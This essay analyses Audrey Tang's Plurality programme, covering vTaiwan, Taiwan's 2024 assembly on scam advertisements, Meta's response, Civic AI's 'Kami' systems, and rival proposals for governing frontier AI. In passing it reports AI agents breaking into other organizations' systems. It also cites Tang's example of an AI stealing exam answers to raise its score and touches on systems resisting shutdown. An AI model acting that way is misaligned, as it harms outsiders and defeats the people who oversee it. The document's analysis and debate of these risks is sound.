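The dispute continued in 2019, when the ministry proposed new limits on the rental cars through which Uber then operated. In *Service Continues*, Uber complained that drivers, rental firms and platforms were left out of the consultation. Uber had an interest in the outcome, but *Regulation of ride hailing apps in selected places* (2020), by Hong Kong's Legislative Council Secretariat, also lists Taiwan among places that made special rules to keep Uber from competing directly with taxis. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2019) interviewed drivers who had worked under three phases of regulation. The drivers felt that the rules made their work legitimate but restricted access to the platforms and changed the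 nature of the job.

Moats and Tseng also question how Polis represented the public. A yes-or-no question made two camps likely from the start, and many statements drew support from both. Some participants asked why the government was consulting anyone when it could enforce existing law. The moderator deleted four such statements, possibly because they were too long. A shorter version, probably the moderator's own, received more negative votes than any other statement. Moats and Tseng acknowledge that their maps leave out negative votes, so the maps may understate how divided people were.

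Defenders of Polis can answer that it was only one stage, and that people could discuss their differences at the meeting. The organizers still had to choose the question and edit the statements, so the software did not remove their power.

### Who takes part, and who has to listen

*Plurality* reports that vTaiwan had about 200,000 users at its peak, or 1% of the population, and that 80% of its 28 deliberations led to "legislative action". These are the organizers' figures, and "legislative action" covers more than passing what participants agreed on. "At its peak" also implies that use has since fallen. Even the most famous deliberation, on Uber, involved about one in 13,000 Taiwanese, all of whom chose to log in.

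The vTaiwan process gave participants influence but no power to decide. *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*, a set of personal notes, reports that the government promised either to act on a consensus or to explain point by point why it could not yet do so. This is more than most online consultations offer, but a ministry could still refuse, and the 2019 dispute suggests how easily a later decision could bypass the process. *vTaiwan* (Hsiao, Lin and colleagues, 2018), the main study from the early years, does little to settle how much influence the process had, because Tang co-wrote it.

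Weyl and Tang reply that vTaiwan was an intensive experiment for committed participants and that they never meant it for everyone. The Computational Democracy Project, which promotes Polis, adds on its *vTaiwan* page that officials from the responsible agencies had to take part, and that more than half of Taiwan's population has used Join, a government petition platform. But using a petition site demands much less than deliberating. Still, there is a good reason not to make online results binding, since that would give power to whoever had the most time to vote.

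### The assembly on AI and scam advertisements

Inviting people at random can reach those who would never log in to vTaiwan. Tang's ministry did this for an alignment assembly, a structured public deliberation on how AI should behave or be governed. An earlier round had helped write guidelines for TAIDE, Taiwan's public language model. The assembly on 23 March 2024 discussed how large platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity", a subject that includes deepfakes, false news and scam advertisements.

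The Ministry of Digital Affairs sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and received 1,760 valid replies, fewer than one in a hundred, according to its report *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*. From these, organizers chose a group that matched the population by gender, age and region. The 447 people who took part met online in 44 groups of about ten, including 12 groups for people in digital jobs. Software from Stanford University managed the speaking turns. Participants read a handbook, watched short videos and questioned experts. Liu (2024) reports in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* that 436 of them completed surveys before and after the event.

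The group was still unusually well educated. About 88% had been to college, and 93% needed a computer or the internet for work, although the organizers had aimed for roughly half. The ministry weighted the results by gender, age and region, which would not correct this.

In the interview that Graham transcribed, Tang describes proposals to curb scam advertising. Advertisers would have to sign their advertisements digitally, and unsigned ones would carry a "probably scam" label. Platforms that ran scam advertisements would pay the victims' losses. If a foreign platform ignored the rules, Taiwan would slow its connection by 1% for each day it did so. Tang says that more than 85% of participants agreed, that the rest could live with the result, and that all the proposals became law.

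The 85% figure in the ministry's report comes from other questions, and none of the survey items in the report covers signing advertisements, compensating victims or slowing connections. After deliberation, 85.3% agreed that platforms should have the main responsibility for information integrity, and 86.2% agreed that the government should. At least 71% must have agreed with both, so the survey did not settle who should be in charge. Support for heavy fines fell from about 90% to 85.5%. Support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell by 27.5 points to 55.6%, which suggests that the discussion made people more cautious.

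These ideas may have come from the group discussions. In a later account, Tang says participants had to convince the nine others at their table before an idea could go further. But when Tang presented the results to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI that April, the main points were labels on AI content, citations, and suspension of accounts that repeatedly deceive people. *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' transcript, mentions digital signatures only as one way to verify content.

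Part of the law also predated the assembly. In June 2023, the Presidential Office (總統府, 2023) published an amendment on advertisements for securities investments. It required platforms to name whoever commissioned and paid for such an advertisement, and made platforms that ran unlawful ones jointly liable for victims' losses. *Platforms have 24 hours to remove fraudulent posts*, by Chung and Chung, reports that police could also order a platform to remove an unlawful advertisement within 24 hours and that each failure carried a fine of NT$120,000.

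The cabinet approved a broader anti-fraud bill in May 2024 (Taipei Times, 2024). Legislators passed it nine weeks later, on 12 July, which is fast for any democracy, and it took effect on 31 July. It required platforms to verify all advertisers, remove fraudulent advertisements promptly and publish transparency reports.

Internal Meta documents suggest another reason for the broader rules. Taiwanese regulators first asked Meta to verify financial advertisers and gave it extra time, according to a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2025). When Meta still failed to satisfy them, they demanded verification of every advertiser. Tang's supporters can reply that the assembly showed legislators that the public would back strong action against platforms, and the ministry's report linked the assembly to the draft law. The assembly is therefore a plausible source of political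 support, but not the origin of joint liability.

### Did the advertisements disappear?

| What fell | By how much | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements for investment scams | 96% | Ministry of Digital Affairs |
| Advertisements that impersonated someone | 94% | Ministry of Digital Affairs |
| Deepfake scams during 2025 | More than 94% | Tang |
| Scam advertisements in Taiwan and Singapore immediately after verification | Up to 29% | Meta's internal tests |

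The ministry and Meta were each measuring their own work. Meta looked at the immediate effect of verification, while the ministry's figures cover two kinds of scam over about a year, during which it also scanned advertisements with AI and opened a portal for public reports. Both could be right, in which case verification explains only part of the fall.

A reporter's experiment offers some outside evidence that the barrier works. The reporter tried to place test advertisements for a dubious investment, but Meta's system did not let the reporter choose Taiwan or Singapore, because both require verification (Taipei Times, 2025).

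Tang's description of the problem as "all but solved" is harder to accept. Taiwan fined Meta about $590,000 for four violations in 2025. The Ministry of Digital Affairs said Taipei's city government was sending Meta removal notices every day or two from May that year. By July 2026, eight volunteers had each filed more than 10,000 reports of suspected online fraud, according to the ministry. A better reporting system may partly explain those reports, but they suggest there was still plenty of fraud.

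Some of the harm also moved abroad. Meta's staff found that when Taiwan blocked an advertisement, the company's software showed it more often to people in other countries, which recovered much of the lost revenue.

Taiwan got Meta, one of the world's largest companies, to change its product. According to Meta's documents, regulators threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Staff calculated that the fines would exceed all of Meta's profits in Taiwan, so Meta rushed to comply. Tang also considers this change in incentives the key to the result. But a government could have threatened the same fines without an assembly, so the episode is better evidence for firm regulation than for Plurality's software.

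### Trust in government

The host of Tang's interview credited Tang with raising trust in the government from single digits to about 70%. The low figure probably comes from President Ma Ying-jeou's approval rating, which one poll put at about 9% in 2013, but approval of a president is not the same as trust in government. Ma's party also lost power in 2016, and the new president, the new governing party and a widely praised pandemic response could all have improved the public mood. Even if openness was part of that pandemic response, as Tang's defenders can argue, digital participation would be one cause among several.

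The ministry measured trust at the 2024 assembly. After one afternoon, the share of participants who trusted the ministry had risen by 9.2 points to 68.2%, and trust in scholars had risen by a similar amount. Deliberation may therefore improve trust among those who take part, at least briefly. But the survey had no comparison group, and 447 participants are too few to change a national figure.

### Taiwan's methods abroad

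Taiwan imported some of its best-known methods. Polis came from the Occupy movement in Seattle, according to Tang, and Stanford's form of deliberative polling had already spread to more than 50 countries. Governments that commit to using the results are less common.

The clearest case of Taiwan's influence abroad is Engaged California, a state platform that Tang helped develop. The state is using it to ask residents how AI affects their work, and Tang says a bill before the state legislature would make it permanent. Other contacts have been more modest. Ministry staff briefed the British government's Policy Lab in 2024 (SayIt, *Conversation with UK Policy Lab and TPX*, 2024), which shows only interest.

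Few governments have copied the advertising rules. Tang knows of no other jurisdiction that combines joint liability with identity checks. According to Meta's documents, its strategy is to accept universal verification only where the law requires it. In Hong Kong, a Meta lobbyist boasted that negotiations had removed a verification requirement for financial advertisers. But Meta's staff concluded that unless verification applied worldwide, scams would move to other countries instead of declining. This gives those countries a reason to follow Taiwan.

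## Whether Plurality could check concentrated AI: the proposals, the rivals and the points in dispute

Taiwan changed how Meta sells advertising without owning any of Meta's technology, and Tang now makes a similar argument about AI as a whole. *Who Controls AI?* (Tang, 2026) calls it a misconception that whoever has the most advanced model is in control. Tang accepts that only a few companies and countries develop such models, but argues that a hospital, employer or ministry still has to approve each important use of them. That institution can set the system's goals, decide how to test it and determine who is accountable if it harms someone. Tang thinks the power lies in this approval, and that too many institutions fail to use it.

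Tang therefore wants organizations that adopt AI to keep a second supplier that could take over the work, records that an outsider can read, and a contractual right to leave. Tang also wants them to practice falling back to a weaker system.

### Civic AI and its Kami systems

The Plurality camp's main proposal for AI is Civic AI, which Tang and Caroline Green launched in March 2026 at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, according to RadicalxChange's *Civic AI Launches at Oxford* (2026). In *Civic AI*, Tang and Green propose many small systems that a community can own, inspect, correct and switch off, instead of one powerful system for everyone. They call each small system a Kami, after the Japanese spirits that watch over a particular river or village.

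The design follows care ethics, a branch of philosophy that starts from relationships between particular people, such as a parent and a child. The people who run a Kami should find out what those closest to a problem need, name someone who must answer for the result, check that the help works, and let the people affected contest it. Users should be able to move to another system without losing their data. Each Kami should also stay local, and it should shut down when nobody needs it. Tang and Green call a principle "decoration" if it does not change who can object or what happens after a failure.

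In an interview that SayIt transcribed, Tang recalls how Tang's father, a former journalist, began talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o after a health scare and found it hard to stop. He concluded that his use of it mostly benefited the company collecting the subscription. The family then set up a Kami on its own computer. Tang's mother wrote its one rule, that every reply should give him peace of mind and make him less dependent on the screen. Tang says it worked but calls it a sample of one.

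Tang has larger uses in mind. A school could adapt a model overnight on the idle machines in its computer room. A factory could train a model to recognize when a machine "sounds off", a skill that senior technicians rarely write down and that the firm loses when they retire. Tang wants the state to provide shared tools for this, much as India provides a payment system that any shopkeeper can use.

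The FAQ for Civic AI also argues on safety grounds that a Kami that looks after one river has less reason to gather power, because it has no mandate over the forest. Its designers can also define its success as the community no longer needing it, which removes a reason to resist a shutdown. These are sensible design goals, but a narrow task does not guarantee good behaviour. Tang has warned elsewhere that an AI that aims only for a high exam score may break in and steal the answers.

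Tang and Green write that Civic AI complements the work of aligning frontier models but "does not solve the control problem from inside a frontier model". Civic AI covers the care homes, classrooms and councils where people already use AI. They also concede that keeping a system local does not prove that the community controls it.

### Public models, public rules and Weyl's superintelligence

Civic AI also needs friendlier markets, and the FAQ lists five ways for governments to create them.

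- Require platforms to let users leave without losing their contacts, as a Utah law does.
- Buy only AI that outsiders can audit, that works with other systems and that citizens' assemblies help govern.
- Offer simple public services that private companies have to beat.
- Make people who pay for political or financial advertising identify themselves.
- Support open models that anyone can adapt.

Taiwan already has a public AI model, TAIDE, which the government started in 2023 for writing and translating in the Chinese used in Taiwan. In remarks published on SayIt, Tang presents it as a way for smaller nations to build their own abilities, so that competence spreads "horizontally, like a school of fish".

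In a November 2025 talk reported in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), Weyl argued that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in corporations, democracies and religions, because they can do things that no individual can. He repeated his 2021 objection to AI that does without people, and added that such systems are dangerous because they lose the feedback that would keep them stable. He also rejected the question of whether East or West will win the AI race, comparing it to a race between two drivers heading towards a wall, in which the winner is the one who swerves.

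Weyl's practical proposals in 2025 were about social media. Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here—and It's Social* (2025) describes a plan to label every post with the communities that endorse or reject it. Communities could then pay to promote material that holds them together.

His definition of superintelligence explains why he prefers tools for groups to substitutes for people, but it leaves open which groups should have power. His list includes corporations, and the camp is worried about a corporation that owns a frontier model.

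### Three rival answers

Network-state advocates such as Srinivasan rely on exit, on the view that people who can leave a community need little other protection from bad rulers. In Buterin's account, they want people to found new communities online, let them grow and later settle somewhere together. Buterin illustrates the difference from Plurality with lab-grown meat, which Florida has banned. Srinivasan would ask how its supporters and opponents could each have their own city, while Weyl and Tang would ask how both could stay free in one society and keep cooperating on everything else.

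The economist Robin Hanson, whom Buterin quotes, gives a deeper reason for exit. He argues that cultures that really disagree about war, family or death cannot share one set of values, so a government that promotes a common culture will suppress some of them. Hanson accepts that variety brings some mistrust and hostility between cultures. This is a serious objection to a programme that looks for agreement between groups. But exit doesn't protect people from harms that spread, such as an AI that attacks computer networks everywhere.

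People who want central control worry most about that kind of harm. They argue that if one careless developer can cause irreversible damage, spreading AI among many developers adds to the danger. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls for a US federal framework covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI. It would have representative government make the main decisions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also proposed that laboratories adopt common capability limits and not cross one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on behalf of Anthropic, which he co-founded. On this view, the dangerous systems would remain however many well-behaved Kamis there were. These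 proposals could also benefit the companies proposing them, since a limit on everyone may protect whichever company is ahead.

A third group thinks that only the law, or public ownership, can make large firms change. Paul Nemitz, a former European Commission official, and two co-authors argue in a 2026 book that three decades of weak regulation produced today's concentrations of wealth and power, according to Tech Policy Press. Meta's response to Taiwan's fines supports them. Their position overlaps with Plurality, though, because most of the five measures in the Civic AI FAQ are regulation or public provision. Weyl and Tang would also give citizens a say in what the rules should be. Antitrust and public ownership would go further by changing who owns the company.

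Some outsiders want to disperse power by other means. The economist Roger Myerson warns that AI could concentrate global power and undermine political institutions. His *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes strengthening those institutions' local foundations, which is close to what Tang wants. Qureshi reports that Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, suggests giving several branches of government access to the best AI. Her plan would use frontier models to check other people who have them, whereas a Kami would be a weaker system.

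### Buterin's criticism from inside

Buterin shares most of the camp's aims, but he sees a problem with very fast growth. A small lead stays proportionally small if every group grows exponentially at the same rate, but faster-than-exponential growth widens the lead until one group is far ahead of everyone else.

A simple model shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that each company's capability x grows at a rate of x², because better AI speeds up the work of improving AI. One company starts at 1.1 and its rival at 1. By the time the rival reaches 10, the leader is at 110, so a 10% lead has become an elevenfold one. Under ordinary exponential growth, the lead would still be 10%.

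There is some evidence of acceleration. The evaluation group METR estimates that Anthropic is developing AI about twice as fast as it was a year ago and attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI itself, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. In the model he uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling labour alone speeds progress up by 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles it. Neither estimate shows that one company will leave the others behind, since its rivals may be accelerating too and can copy its methods.

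Buterin proposes changing who gains from growth. Democratic methods such as quadratic funding would pay for goods that everyone can use, and someone who built something very powerful would own only part of it. He argues that Plurality and fast technological progress would then support each other. But a company has no reason to hand over part of its most valuable asset unless the law requires it, and a country that passes such a law alone may lose the company. The law would also have to come early, because a firm that already dominated could resist it.

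Buterin also finds the book's aims modest. Weyl and Tang hope to raise economic output by 10%, add a percentage point to growth and extend life by two decades. He calls these ambitious goals for ten years, but he wants a future thousands of times better than the present. One percentage point is about 14 times what Acemoglu expected generative AI to add to annual growth, so whether the aims are modest depends on whose forecast of AI is right.

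Buterin also complains that the parts of Plurality are loosely connected. Someone can believe that voting rules should account for social ties and still think that the best art comes from a single author. The principles can also support opposite conclusions. Giving more weight to independent voices could favor billionaires in a world of similar governments, or active governments in a world of similar billionaires. The same ambiguity applies to AI companies, so the theory alone does not determine how much power they should have. Buterin recommends using Plurality as a source of ideas alongside other ways of thinking.

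### Is control of deployment enough?

Tang's claim about deployment is strongest for AI that an institution buys. A hospital can refuse a system that it cannot inspect, and a government can fine a platform. The claim is weaker when a company uses a model it built, for example to help develop the next one, because no hospital or ministry has to approve that work. As Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says, AI increasingly helps to build its successors, and the world cannot see what goes on inside these companies.

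In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang gives the example of OpenAI having its GPT-5.6 Sol model carry out the later training of a smaller model, Luna. Researchers gave brief instructions, and Sol chose the settings, allocated the chips and checked the run. Tang does not think this case was necessarily dangerous, because the smaller model was less capable, but OpenAI was the builder, the deployer and the judge.

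AI can also harm people who never agreed to use it. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, recounts that in 2026 AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into the systems of other organizations, which had no say in whether the agents were used.

Tang accepts part of this, saying in the same September interview that translation and other uses known to be safe should speed up, and that computing power meant for "unknown territory" should go to them instead. Only someone with authority over the laboratories could make that happen. Controlling deployment may be enough for a school or a care home, but it does not cover the research that worries Tang most.

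### Do local systems depend on the giants?

Tang's family Kami runs on Gemma 4, which Google trained. TAIDE also adapts models whose basic abilities Taiwan did not create. Its developers built the first versions on Meta's Llama 2, according to *TAIDE has achieved success in one year* (2024), from Taiwan's national computing centre, NCHC. They upgraded to Llama 3 within two weeks of its release, according to AI Taiwan's *Taiwan-developed generative AI system set to benefit all sectors* (2024). Later versions use Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 3. TAIDE's *Key Research and Development Activities Timeline* lists a February 2026 update with more training on Taiwanese data, which improved the model's grasp of local history and everyday speech.

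Tang replies that the supplier should be replaceable. These are open-weight models, so anyone can download the numbers that make them work. Google cannot take back a copy already on someone's laptop, and Tang tests for independence by switching the computer to airplane mode. Tang explains that a Kami's memory also stays with its users, so they can swap one model for another. This is a good answer for today's systems, but future ones still depend on large companies continuing to publish models, because pretraining, the expensive first stage of learning from huge amounts of text, is "cloud-only for now", according to Tang.

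How much users lose by relying on open models depends on the test.

| Comparison | How far the best open models trail |
|---|---|
| General capability, early 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| Hacking and cyber defence, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks (same comparison) | 8–10 months |

The first two figures come from the research group Epoch AI, and the other two from a comparison of 17 benchmarks. Private benchmarks may be the better measure, since developers cannot train for questions they have not seen. The best open models tend to need far more memory than the 16-gigabyte laptops Tang recommends have, so a typical Kami will be further behind. That lag hardly matters for transcribing speech or answering a patient's letter, but it matters much more for defending a network against someone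 with a newer model. If growth accelerates, as Buterin assumes, the same delay in months would mean a widening gap in ability.

Kaplan's account of Anthropic's progress is somewhat encouraging for the camp. He writes that better algorithms have contributed more than computing power to recent gains, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Outsiders had usually guessed too high. If methods matter more than the size of the final training run, a public laboratory could catch up on a smaller budget, provided it knew the methods. But Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and companies guard what they learn. Anthropic removed information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because it could speed up other developers.

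Openness also carries risks. Epoch AI's researchers used the open model GLM 5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 per attack, before users had received the updates. In a July 2026 talk transcribed by SayIt (2026), Tang welcomed both a statement by technology leaders in favour of open models and "Pacing the Frontier", a declaration calling for tools to slow automated AI development when necessary. Tang sees both as signs that the industry is learning to care. But the two goals are in tension, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

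### Can deliberation bind anyone?

Tang no longer says that Taiwan's assembly on scam advertisements wrote the law. In September 2026, Tang said the assembly had secured a promise of a response but no commitment to implement its ideas, and that a cabinet bill was already under way. Every successful process in Taiwan had someone in authority who agreed beforehand to respond, and Tang says the tools "change nothing" without that agreement.

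Politicians can ignore public opinion on AI when they haven't agreed to respond to it. Hendrix reports that in five national polls of Americans in 2026, between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. President Trump rejected a slowdown anyway. The camp can answer that a poll is not a deliberation and that an assembly would give politicians a clearer mandate. But a president could also ignore the conclusions of an assembly of 447 people held by video call.

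Tang wants governments to commit in advance to answering an assembly and to refusing some demands, such as mass censorship, however popular those became. Advocates can also win office. Team Mirai, a Japanese party built around deliberative technology, has 11 of the 465 seats in the lower house. Both routes depend on the state, which is a concession to the camp's third group of rivals.

Citizens' groups face the same limit when they inspect companies. Tang (2026), in *Democratization*, argues that no ministry can monitor millions of AI agents, so cooperatives, charities and other independent groups should audit the agents and probe them for weaknesses. METR, a nonprofit, had unusually good access to Anthropic, but the company could redact anything not already public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose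 the redactions. Auditors would need a legal right to see and publish more than a company allows.

### Can it keep pace?

Taiwan took less than four months to get from the assembly to a law, about as long as the best open models took to catch up with the frontier in early 2026. Tang and Green propose to address the problem of speed by splitting decisions into two lanes. In the slow lane, citizens decide on rights, forbidden uses and the conditions that should trigger a pause. In the fast lane, a system can act at machine speed within those limits, and its operators set up automatic reversal of any change that breaks them. They compare this with a constitution, which changes slowly while governments make daily decisions under it. They also expect AI to help in the slow lane by summarizing and translating what thousands of people say.

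This should work for dangers that people can describe beforehand. A care home can forbid an AI to change a prescription, and a program can enforce the rule. General-purpose systems are harder to cover, since citizens would have to anticipate abilities that the systems' developers have not yet found. Tang similarly said in September that AI's abilities grow month by month and society's capacity to check them cannot keep up.

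Pachocki's plan for frontier laboratories also sets a limit in advance and a condition for crossing it. The limits would rest partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan finds loss useful for forecasting a model's strength, but warns that it leaves out the later training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A model could therefore become more dangerous without crossing the limit. An assembly could help decide how much understanding is enough before a laboratory goes further, but experts would still have to design the test. Under Pachocki's proposal, each laboratory would also be responsible for holding itself to its own limits.
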